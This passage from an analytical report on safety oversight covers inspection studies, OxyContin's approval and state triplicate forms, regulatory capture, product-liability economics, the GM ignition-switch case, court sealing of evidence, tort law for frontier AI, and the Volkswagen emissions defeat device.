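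The study found no sign of the job losses that employers often blame on inspections. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The estimated change in sales is close to zero, but this result is much less informative because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

Levine described the design as a randomised trial, the gold standard for this sort of question, but the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate" in its review. The inspecting agency chose whom to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had chosen from, so they built the comparison group by matching. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely. The study covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in hazardous industries,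 in one state.

A later federal study did assign inspections by a proper lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises its results for 13,251 high-injury workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, over the year of the visit and the next three, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This estimate is conservative because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which shrinks the gap between the groups. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%.

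These studies give good reason to think that inspections work, but the effect is modest. Injuries fell by only about a tenth at the California firms that inspectors visited. The larger problem is that inspectors reach few workplaces. If they visited 1% of workplaces a year and never returned to the same one within five years, about 5% would have had a recent visit. If each visit cut injuries by 9.4% for five years, inspections would prevent only about 0.5% of all injuries. The true figure is probably higher, since inspectors favour dangerous workplaces. The threat of a visit may also improve safety at workplaces that are not inspected, but the California study could not measure that.

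Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most. OSHA has tended to pick workplaces with bad records, which are an imperfect guide to current danger.

### What federal approval missed

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995, and the case illustrates most of the ways safety agencies typically miss dangers. Each tablet held a large dose of oxycodone, a morphine-like drug, and released it over twelve hours. By the FDA's own account, officials believed that slow release would make the drug less attractive to abuse because it gave no sudden high. They relied partly on the record of a similar slow-release morphine tablet, sold since 1987 without significant reports of abuse.

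Crushing an OxyContin tablet released the whole dose at once. The FDA knew that people might crush the tablets, because the label warned that injecting a crushed one could kill, but it had no evidence then that swallowing or snorting crushed tablets would become widespread. The label also said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue built its launch around that claim, and marketed OxyContin to family doctors for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, a use for which few doctors had prescribed strong opioids. OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001.

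The FDA assessed whether the drug was safe for patients who took it as directed. Much of the harm came from misuse and from sales visits made after approval. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA and Purdue had no plan for managing the risk of abuse at the time of approval, and that data on abuse were not reliable, comprehensive or timely. Purdue had far better information about its own marketing.

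The FDA responded slowly. It added its strongest type of warning to OxyContin's label in July 2001 and sent Purdue a warning letter about its advertisements in January 2003. Between 1999 and 2002, the number of people who reported using OxyContin for non-medical purposes grew from about 400,000 to 1.9 million. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to require formal risk programmes. A programme for long-acting opioids as a class followed in July 2012, after a long consultation that included a working group of 22 drug companies. The FDA says it reworded the drug's approved use in 2001 to help doctors choose suitable patients, but Alpert and colleagues say the new wording expanded the market for chronic use.

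### Five states with paper forms

Some states had a rule that helped, although it wasn't written for OxyContin. Under a triplicate programme, doctors had to prescribe Schedule II drugs on a special state form with three copies: one for the doctor, one for the pharmacy, and one for a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. The forms were a nuisance, and doctors disliked the thought of an official reviewing their decisions. California adopted the first programme in 1939. When OxyContin went on sale in January 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had active programmes.

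Alpert and colleagues obtained internal documents, uncovered by lawsuits and state investigations, showing that Purdue had studied the problem before the launch. In focus groups, doctors in triplicate states showed little interest in the drug, and the consultants advised Purdue to promote it only in other states. By 2000, states without the forms were receiving more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as states with them.

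To estimate what this did to deaths, Alpert and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much the overdose death rate changed after 1996 in states without triplicate forms, then subtracted the change in the five states with them:

effect = (change in states without forms) − (change in states with forms)

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the two groups, as well as national changes that affected both equally. The triplicate states had the higher overdose death rate before 1996, but within a few years of the launch their rate was lower, and the gap kept growing.

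| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without forms | Increase over the rate expected with forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had been triplicate states at the launch.

The design supports a causal conclusion only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without OxyContin. Several checks suggest they would have. Their death rates had moved roughly in parallel before 1996. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that was mostly exempt from the forms because it was in Schedule III, were nearly identical in the two groups throughout. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths did not show the same change after 1996, which counts against a general explanation such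 as economic decline. The researchers also tried replacing the five triplicate states with other sets of five, and no other set had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods.

Indiana and Michigan dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, and overdose deaths there grew almost exactly as they did in states that had never had one. If the forms had worked by teaching doctors lasting habits of caution, those two states should have kept some of the benefit. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the forms mattered mainly because they kept Purdue's sales effort away in 1996. The gap between triplicate states and the rest outlived the programmes, all of which had ended by 2004, because Purdue kept directing its visits to the doctors who already prescribed most.

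There is strong evidence that the launch and marketing of OxyContin caused many deaths and that having the forms in 1996 protected five states. This does not mean that a state adopting paper forms today would see a similar benefit. The evidence on marketing is also partly indirect, because the researchers had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's spending at the launch and relied on its documents and on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016. If Purdue moved sales staff from the five states to the others, part of the gap in deaths could reflect extra deaths in those other states. The forms also restricted treatment. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors had requested them, so the rest could not prescribe Schedule II painkillers to patients who needed them. The study does not estimate the benefits of pain relief.

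The state rule worked even though nobody in state government had discovered that OxyContin was dangerous. A precaution that covers a whole class of products can work against dangers that nobody outside the company knows about, and this one did not rely on the manufacturer's claim about slow release. Its weakness was that it did not cover drugs outside the class. Hydrocodone combination products stayed in Schedule III until October 2014, some 21 months after an FDA advisory committee voted to move them.

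### Capture

The best-known explanation for failures like these is capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it regulates. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. He predicted that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Established firms may press for rules that keep competitors out or for weaker rules. Officials can also sincerely come to share an industry's outlook, which scholars call cultural capture.

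Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades, is evidence of what one interested lawyer expected, not of what the commission did. Purdue's documents have the same limitation. Its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to influence opioid rules in triplicate states, and within five years all the triplicate programmes had gone. This sequence suggests capture, but Texas and Illinois replaced their forms with electronic systems, which a state might well do for its own reasons, and the budget entry alone doesn't establish whether Purdue's money changed anything. Engstrom (2013) adds that the concept is hard to pin down, since almost any policy position can be presented as serving the public.

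The strongest reply to the charge comes from Moss and Carpenter in the same book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. They separate weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no regulation. In a simplified version of their formula, a regulation with benefits B and costs K, which loses C to industry influence, is still worth having as long as

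B − K − C > 0

If a rule brings $100 million in benefits, costs $40 million and loses $25 million to lobbying, the public is still $35 million better off, and abolishing the rule because of the lobbying would lose that gain. Moss and Carpenter find little credible evidence of strong capture and suspect that it is rare. They also cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that decisions can favour industry even when regulators are trying to serve the public. In a complicated field, most people who understand the product may work for the companies, so even an honest regulator has to rely on them.

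This is a convincing case for keeping imperfect agencies, but an agency that does more good than harm can still miss dangers that a company wants to hide, and so can McCarty's honest regulator. A source of information that the company doesn't control would help both of them, such as the worker whose complaint brings an inspector to the factory.

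## Courts and private enforcement: lawsuits after harm

A court can order a company to hand over its files, so plaintiffs do not have to rely on the company's account of itself. But an ordinary claim for damages cannot start until somebody has been hurt and has found a lawyer who thinks the case will pay.

### A damages case from start to finish

Suppose the battery of an electric bicycle catches fire while charging and burns its owner's hands so badly that she can no longer do her job. Her treatment, lost earnings and pain come to $600,000. In the United States she would probably look for a lawyer who charges a contingency fee, meaning a share of whatever she wins, often a third, and nothing if she loses. If she has an even chance of winning $600,000, the expected fee at one third is $100,000, so the lawyer takes the case if the engineers and the months of work will cost $70,000. If she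 had lost $300,000, the expected fee would be $50,000, and the lawyer would turn her away even though her claim was just as good.

Next she has to prove that the battery, not the wall socket, started the fire. In a negligence case, she also has to prove that the manufacturer took too little care. Under some stricter product rules, she has to prove that the battery was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In either case, she has to show that her account is more likely true than not.

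Most of the evidence about fault is in the manufacturer's files. The plaintiff obtains it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Her lawyer can ask for test results and other customers' complaints, and can question the engineers under oath. The judge usually issues a protective order that bars the lawyers from showing this material to anyone outside the case.

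Suppose the company's files contain an engineer's warning about overheating, and the company offers the plaintiff $450,000 on condition that she keeps quiet. A jury might give her nothing, and her lawyer, like injury lawyers generally, gets paid only if the case settles or she wins (Claims Journal, 2019), so she accepts. Nearly all product-liability cases end before trial, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019).

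The last step is for other companies to learn from the case. A public verdict would show every battery maker what a jury considers careless and how much that carelessness costs. They learn much less from a confidential settlement, though they still know that people sue. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) estimates that Americans filed about 79,000 product-liability cases in 2006.

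### Where cases die

Rose-Ackerman cites research on medical malpractice which found that many injuries never lead to a lawsuit. An obvious reason is that some losses are too small to sue over. If the bicycle battery merely wears out a year early, each owner loses perhaps $80, and no lawyer will take a claim that small. If 200,000 owners lose that much, their losses total $16 million, and the company keeps that money unless somebody can join the claims together.

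Other cases fail because of delay. An injured person usually has only a few years to sue, and some American states also block claims over a product a set number of years after its sale, even if no one has fallen ill yet. Even without a time limit, a case becomes harder to prove as employers throw away records and witnesses die.

A valid claim can fail because the plaintiff can't prove what caused the harm. If 10 in every 1,000 people get an illness anyway, and a solvent raises the number to 15 among its users, then the solvent causes a third of its users' cases, but no doctor can tell which third. The chance that the solvent caused any one patient's illness is 33%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. If the court has only these figures, all 15 patients lose and the manufacturer pays nothing for the five illnesses it caused. If the solvent raised the number to 25, the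 chance would be 60%, all 25 could win, and the manufacturer would pay for ten illnesses it did not cause. Liability based on this kind of evidence works poorly for any product that makes a common illness somewhat more common.

### More harm than the company can pay for

Liability gives a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it causes, too little reason to be careful. The size of this shortfall depends on how much the company can pay. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100 and a company can choose how much care to take. The last column of the table extends this example to a company that can pay only 20.

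| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care plus expected loss | Cost to a company that can pay only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 7.6 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents losses of 5. A strictly liable company that can pay in full faces the same costs as society, so it also chooses moderate care. The company that can pay only 20 does best by taking no care. It would need assets of at least 60 for moderate care to be worth its cost.

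The gap is much wider for a catastrophe. A company with $1 billion in assets might sell a product with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to prevent the other 98% of the harm. Like the chemical company with $10 million in assets, it would turn down a safeguard that cost far less than the harm it prevented.

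A company that can pay at most $1 billion in damages would also prioritize the wrong dangers. Removing a 2% annual chance of a $1 billion harm saves it an expected $20 million a year, while removing a 1% annual chance of a $50 billion harm saves it only $10 million. If it can afford to remove only one, it will choose the first, although the expected harm from the second is 25 times greater.

Requiring insurance helps a little. If the company had to carry $4 billion of cover, victims could collect $5 billion, a tenth of the harm, and the insurer would have a reason to check what the company was doing. The company's owners may also have more to lose than its accounts show, because in a bankruptcy they would lose its future profits as well as its buildings.

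### Stopping an activity, and checking the regulator

Courts have two other powers that do not depend on a claim for damages. The first is the injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction works even against a company that could never pay for the harm. To get one before harm occurs, though, the plaintiff generally has to persuade a judge that the harm is likely and that money could not repair it later. The judge also weighs any harm the order would do to the company and the public. Outsiders often have to make this argument before they have obtained any of the company's documents through discovery.

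Judges can be reluctant to shut down something valuable. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany proved that its dust and vibration were damaging their property. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. New York's highest court granted an injunction that would end once the company paid for those losses, so the plant stayed open.

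The second power is judicial review, in which a court checks whether a regulator followed the law and gave adequate reasons for a decision. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, dropped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm, which had an interest in fewer crash injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Companies also use judicial review to weaken safety rules. In 1991, after a challenge from industry, a federal appeals court overturned most of a national ban on asbestos products.

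Judicial review works best on decisions that an agency has announced and explained, and is much weaker when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law in a particular case.

### Suing in an official's place

Lawmakers who want more lawsuits than injured people would bring on their own can write statutes that make suing worthwhile. This is the idea behind private enforcement, and its main devices differ in who has a reason to use them.

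The simplest way to make small claims worth bringing is a statutory right to sue for a fixed sum. American law lets people claim $500 for some kinds of unwanted automated telephone call, without proving how much the call harmed them. A class action instead joins many similar claims into one case, in which a few people represent the rest. The owners of the worn-out batteries could sue together for $16 million, enough to interest a lawyer. Polinsky and Shavell mention a class of about six million users of diet drugs. When each member might receive only a few dollars, the lawyer has the strongest incentive to pursue the case.

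Citizen suit provisions, such as the one in the Clean Air Act of 1970, let people sue a polluter for breaking the rules, or sue the regulator for failing to do what the statute requires. They must give 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the polluter in court. Fines go to the government, so the people who sue are mostly neighbours and campaign groups who want the pollution to stop. They can recover their legal costs if they win.

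The False Claims Act rewards informants such as the bookkeeper whose clinic billed for appointments that never happened. A company that defrauds the federal government owes three times the loss, plus penalties. The informant receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. If the clinic had stolen $2 million, it would owe $6 million before penalties. The bookkeeper, who may never work in the industry again, could collect between $900,000 and $1.5 million if the government took over the case.

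| Device | Who has a reason to start it | What they gain | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claim | An injured person with a large loss | Compensation | Small, late or untraceable harm |
| Class action | Lawyers | A share of a large total | Claims too different to join together |
| Citizen suit | Neighbours and campaign groups | An end to the violation | Dangers that break no rule |
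| Informant's suit | Employees | A share of the money recovered | Harms that do not cost the government money |

The informant's suit is the only one of the four that pays a company insider to reveal what outsiders do not know. But it covers only fraud against the government, so it was no use to the technician in the water heater story.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 General Motors (GM) began making cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position at full speed. The engine would stall, the power steering and power brakes would stop working, and the front airbags might not open in a crash. GM's engineers knew before production that the switch did not meet the company's own specification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*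 (2015). They later rejected a change to the key that would have greatly reduced the problem for less than a dollar a car. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, told the Senate that the engineers who examined the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that it disabled the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They treated the stalling as an inconvenience, so they argued about whether a repair was worth the money.

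*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015) shows that NHTSA had good early clues to the ignition defect in GM cars. In September 2003, a driver reported that a Saturn Ion had shut off three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In June 2007, GM sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt. The trooper had concluded that the key had probably slipped, preventing the airbags from opening, and had found five complaints about the Cobalt's ignition on NHTSA's website. Two NHTSA staff members read the report, but neither recorded the connection.

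That November, NHTSA's defects office turned down a proposal to investigate airbags that had failed to open in the Cobalt and the Ion, and kept no record of why. A senior official asked for more information, but the employee who was following the issue left in 2008 and nobody took it over. The same auditors found that by 2014 one person was doing the first screening of about 330 complaints a day and setting aside nine in ten. The office had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records, and its director said that it relied on an "honor system".

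The majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) that NHTSA had enough information to spot a possible defect by 2007. Fleet Management Weekly reported that two Democrats accepted that NHTSA had missed chances but replied that GM knew "much, much more". Both points seem right. NHTSA had the clues and the power to act, but it failed to trace the harm to its source.

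A lawsuit got past that step. Brooke Melton, 29, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power on a Georgia highway and hit an oncoming car. Her parents sued in June 2011. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, their lawyer, Lance Cooper, first asked GM about the power steering because the family had received a recall notice about it soon after the crash. The car's data recorder then showed that the whole car had lost power, and Cooper found bulletins from 2005 and 2006 in which GM had told its dealers that drivers could accidentally turn off the ignition. He revised the complaint in March 2013 to say that the key had moved (Claims Journal, 2014).

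The decisive evidence came from an expert whom Cooper hired to take apart and compare switches. GM had strengthened the switch in 2006, but the engineer who approved the change kept the old part number and later told the company's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. GM's investigators could not explain why cars from the 2008 model year onwards had a much better accident record. According to Valukas, they understood why only when the family's expert described the difference between the switches in 2013.

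GM still took ten more months to recall the cars. It was ordering hundreds of thousands of replacement parts in December 2013, almost two months before the recall, according to e-mails described by Insurance Journal (2014). The law requires carmakers to report a safety defect within five days. In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had hidden the defect from NHTSA and the public. Some of its staff had known since spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. The admission does not settle what happened in earlier years. Valukas blamed incompetence, while the Meltons' lawyers alleged a cover-up, the ABA Journal reported. Fortune (2017) reports 124 deaths, 275 injuries, and about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements for GM.

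A company can also try to use bankruptcy to reduce what it owes. GM argued that its 2009 reorganisation freed it from claims over older defects. A lower court rejected this argument, and in 2017 the Supreme Court let that ruling stand.

GM had been settling other families' claims over these cars since as early as 2005 and had insisted on secrecy, according to MPR News' *GM recall* (2014). Cooper first blamed the switch 21 months after filing the suit, and public records of those settlements might have pointed him to it sooner. The records might also have helped NHTSA, although it had overlooked the trooper's report and could have overlooked them too.

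An article for company lawyers in ACC Docket doubts that even GM's legal staff, who had been seeing the claims since 2006, could have noticed a pattern. It gives hypothetical yearly totals of 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12 claims for the ignition, among far larger numbers for other parts, and argues that only a statistician could tell such a rise from chance. That is a fair point about counting claims, but a lawyer with one wrecked car can find a defect without a trend if they have a good idea of which part to remove and examine.

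Brooke Melton's parents first settled with GM for $5 million. They then asked GM to cancel the agreement and sued again, alleging that the company had withheld evidence. Claims Journal (2015) reported that the terms of the second settlement are confidential.

The threat of lawsuits did little to make GM act while its engineers did not think they had a safety problem. Changing the key on all 2.59 million recalled cars would have cost less than $2.6 million, about a thousandth of what GM ended up paying. In 2011 its outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, but the company's investigation still dragged on. A lawyer for one family uncovered the defect during a lawsuit by continuing to ask about a single car.

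### Evidence under seal

Judges often seal safety evidence. Levine and Girion (2019) described a Reuters investigation of the practice to Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*. Reporters used machine learning to search records of 3.2 million federal civil suits and found that judges had let the parties seal something in at least 65% of product-liability cases. Because the sealed papers might be medical records, the reporters then spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product cases from the previous 20 years, which together covered nearly 250,000 lawsuits. In about half of these groups, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety. In 85% of those, the judge gave no explanation, although most courts require one.

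The reporters inferred what was under seal from unredacted passages and other public filings, so they may have misjudged some cases and missed others. Their sample covers only very large federal cases. Within those limits, their analysis is far better evidence than anyone had before. In 1991 the law professor Arthur Miller argued that nobody had shown that court secrecy harmed public safety, and opponents of reform cited him for decades. Miller told Reuters that its analysis helped fill the gap.

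The best-documented example involves OxyContin. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001, and its lawyers obtained thousands of pages of internal records. In 2004 Judge Booker T. Stephens ruled that a jury could find Purdue's sales pitch dishonest. He sealed the evidence behind the ruling, and later said he had done so because both sides asked him to. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, about three days of OxyContin sales in 2000. At least 16 other judges allowed similar sealing. The records showed that the drug often wore off well before the promised twelve hours, and that sales staff answered doctors' concerns by recommending larger doses. The public learned this in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* published leaked copies.

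Sealing also kept evidence from the regulator. Philip Thomas, a lawyer in Mississippi, received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records and asked to share 21 documents with the FDA. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. Purdue says it had given the agency "all or most" of them.

Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths in the twelve years after Stephens's ruling, and says that hundreds of thousands of people died or suffered serious injury after judges sealed evidence in a handful of cases. Neither figure shows how much of this harm the sealing caused. Publishing the evidence earlier would probably have led doctors to prescribe less, but by 2016 many of the deaths involved heroin and other illicit drugs, and no one has estimated how many deaths it would have prevented.

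The company, the injured person's lawyer and the judge all have reasons to accept secrecy. The company protects its reputation. The lawyer, whose duty is to the client rather than to future victims, avoids months of argument, and so does a judge with a crowded schedule. There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. Documents may contain real trade secrets, and untested accusations can mislead the public. West Virginia's deputy attorney general said the state got the evidence only by agreeing to secrecy, so a blanket ban might leave lawyers with fewer documents.

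A narrower remedy lets lawyers share safety evidence with the regulator while keeping it from everyone else. NHTSA issued guidance to judges on this in 2016. In 2017 it opened an investigation into Goodyear tires on motor homes, and said it could do so partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records. The FDA had issued no such guidance when Reuters published its report.

### Whether product lawsuits are worth their cost

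Polinsky and Shavell argue that for many products, the benefits of product liability are too small to justify its expense. Liability can make products safer, make prices reflect risk, and compensate victims, but they count only what it adds to what would happen anyway. A carmaker already loses customers if its cars kill people, and already has to meet safety regulations, so lawsuits can improve safety only where these fall short. Polinsky and Shavell report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Victims also often have insurance that would pay for some or all of their losses without a lawsuit.

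However, legal costs come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Suppose victims receive $10 million through the courts and the lawyers cost $11 million. If insurers would have covered $7 million of the losses anyway, the extra compensation is $3 million. Even counting all of that as a gain, the lawsuits would have to prevent $8 million of harm to be worth bringing.

Polinsky and Shavell think the claim applies best to widely sold products, such as cars and medicines, because buyers and regulators tend to notice problems with them. The case for liability is stronger for products with few buyers, and stronger still when a company injures strangers, as in an oil spill, since strangers cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell do not call for immediate changes to the law.

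John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal the same year with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argue that the evidence falls far short of showing that liability adds nothing to safety or compensation for widely sold products. They also object to judging the law purely by costs and benefits, because the law lets injured people hold a company answerable for wronging them. The second objection will not persuade a reader who cares only about preventing accidents, but the first should. Studies that find no measurable effect for a few products are weak evidence that liability has none, particularly when it applies almost everywhere and researchers have few places without it for comparison.

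The ignition switch defect counts against Polinsky and Shavell's argument. The Cobalt was a widely sold car in a regulated industry, yet neither its buyers nor its regulator stopped GM for over a decade. One case cannot overturn a claim about averages, but this one suggests that their list of product liability's benefits is too short. The Melton lawsuit's main contribution was information, which a regulator can use to recall millions of cars. That benefit shrinks whenever a judge seals the file, so the value of product liability depends partly on how courts handle secrecy.

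### Lawsuits over frontier AI

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, consider how much of this would carry over to companies that build frontier AI. Tort law is the body of law that lets people sue for harm that others have wrongfully caused them. They published in May 2024, before the present lawsuits against AI companies, so they were reasoning from general principles with almost no cases to go on.

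There are several arguments for using tort law to oversee AI developers. American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, so it covered AI developers when hardly any regulation did. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. Lobbyists would also find it harder to sway many courts across many states than one agency. Complying with regulations does not usually protect a company from being found negligent, so the company has a reason to do more than the regulations require.

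They nevertheless call its role "subsidiary", and say that if forced to choose they would probably prefer regulation. Their reasons largely match the places where other damages cases die:

- Cause is hard to prove. Someone whose bank password a criminal steals with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved.
- Some harms, such as damage to elections, injure no particular person in a way that a court can easily put a price on. Others fall on many people in many places.
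- A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Judges also sometimes limit liability when the total would be enormous.
- Courts move slowly. Years or decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most claims settle before a court has decided anything that would guide other companies.

The problem of proof is probably worse for AI than for cars. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the law has not settled whether the developer is. Lawyers would also have to find out why the model gave that advice, which even its developer may be unable to explain. The Meltons' expert could put two switches side by side, but someone harmed by an AI system will often have no copy of the model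 to examine. The company will also hold the records of what the system did, so the case will depend even more on discovery.

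## Public scrutiny: journalists, outside researchers and insiders

Public scrutiny is the easiest of the four kinds of oversight to begin. A reporter can start work without an injured client, and a researcher with the right equipment can test a product without asking a judge for the company's files. But it also has the least power to correct the problems it finds, because reporters and researchers cannot order anyone to do anything.

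### How exposure becomes correction

Exposure starts when a reporter or researcher gets access to a document, a person who will talk, or the product itself. They check what they learn, because a mistake could ruin their reputation or bring a lawsuit, and then publish it. Any consequences depend on the audience. Customers may buy something else, investors may sell their shares, voters may complain to politicians, and officials may open an investigation.

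The company changes course if somebody in that audience both cares and can penalize it. Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about hazards there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. In the water heater story, the tenants cared but the landlords bought the heaters, so the front-page coverage changed nothing. A company in that position can usually wait for the story to pass, unless an official with legal powers takes it up.

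### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog and can trigger asthma attacks. From the 2007 model year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the NOx limit for new cars by more than 90%. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, supervisors at the company realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limit and also attracted enough American buyers. Their engineers instead wrote software that recognised an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, and Volkswagen sold the cars as "clean diesel".

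The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, certified the cars based on what Volkswagen's staff wrote in the applications. Carmakers also ran most of the later checks on cars already in use. Yacobucci notes in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015) that the EPA's own laboratory tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and that neither its tests nor the carmakers' checks indicated a problem. Ten times as many standard laboratory tests would probably have found nothing either, because the software recognised those tests. Computer scientists who later extracted the code found that it had room for up to ten test profiles, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. The Fiat 500X used a cruder method, running its emissions controls for the first 26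 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, roughly the length of many tests.

The people who exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud were not looking for it. Measurements on European roads had shown diesel cars emitting far more NOx than they did in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a small non-profit research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, so it decided to test cars sold in the United States, where limits were stricter. The ICCT invited bids in November 2012, and West Virginia University tested three cars between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a researcher at the university.

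The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, so a manufacturer could evidently do much better. Both Volkswagens then passed the official test in CARB's laboratory.

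The ICCT told CARB, the EPA and Volkswagen what it had found and published the report in May 2014, with little immediate effect. The researchers knew that the cars were dirty on the road but not why. According to Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, they were so sure Volkswagen would fix the problem that they did not check with CARB afterwards. Volkswagen had known of the results since March, according to Automotive Fleet. It blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall in December.

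The case could have ended there, but CARB's technicians kept asking Volkswagen to explain the excess emissions and concluded that they were not getting the full story. CARB's *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen* recounts that they then designed their own test cycles, and that Volkswagen could not explain the results. The agencies also refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company accounted for the emissions. On 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the ICCT's report, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated.

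The EPA announced the violations on 18 September, and CARB's version of the announcement covered about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days. The software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in June 2016 and $4.3 billion in penalties in January 2017, when the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes including obstruction of justice.

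The university's road tests gave the regulators a clue that their own methods could not have produced, but getting a confession required a regulator with the power to refuse a certificate.

European authorities had less excuse for missing the clue, since the first worrying measurements came from European roads. Yacobucci attributes this to European limits applying only when a car was new. Governments relied on testing before sale and had no programme for checking cars in use. The law was also less clear. In 2020 the EU's highest court had to settle what counted as a prohibited device, and ICCT says many of the methods it ruled out had been common among diesel manufacturers. The rules may not be the whole explanation. National authorities also had a motive not to look hard, because they were approving cars built by some of their countries' largest employers, but this doesn't prove that they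 acted on it. The EU now requires its member states to run a minimum number of independent tests each year.

### What exposure catches and what it misses

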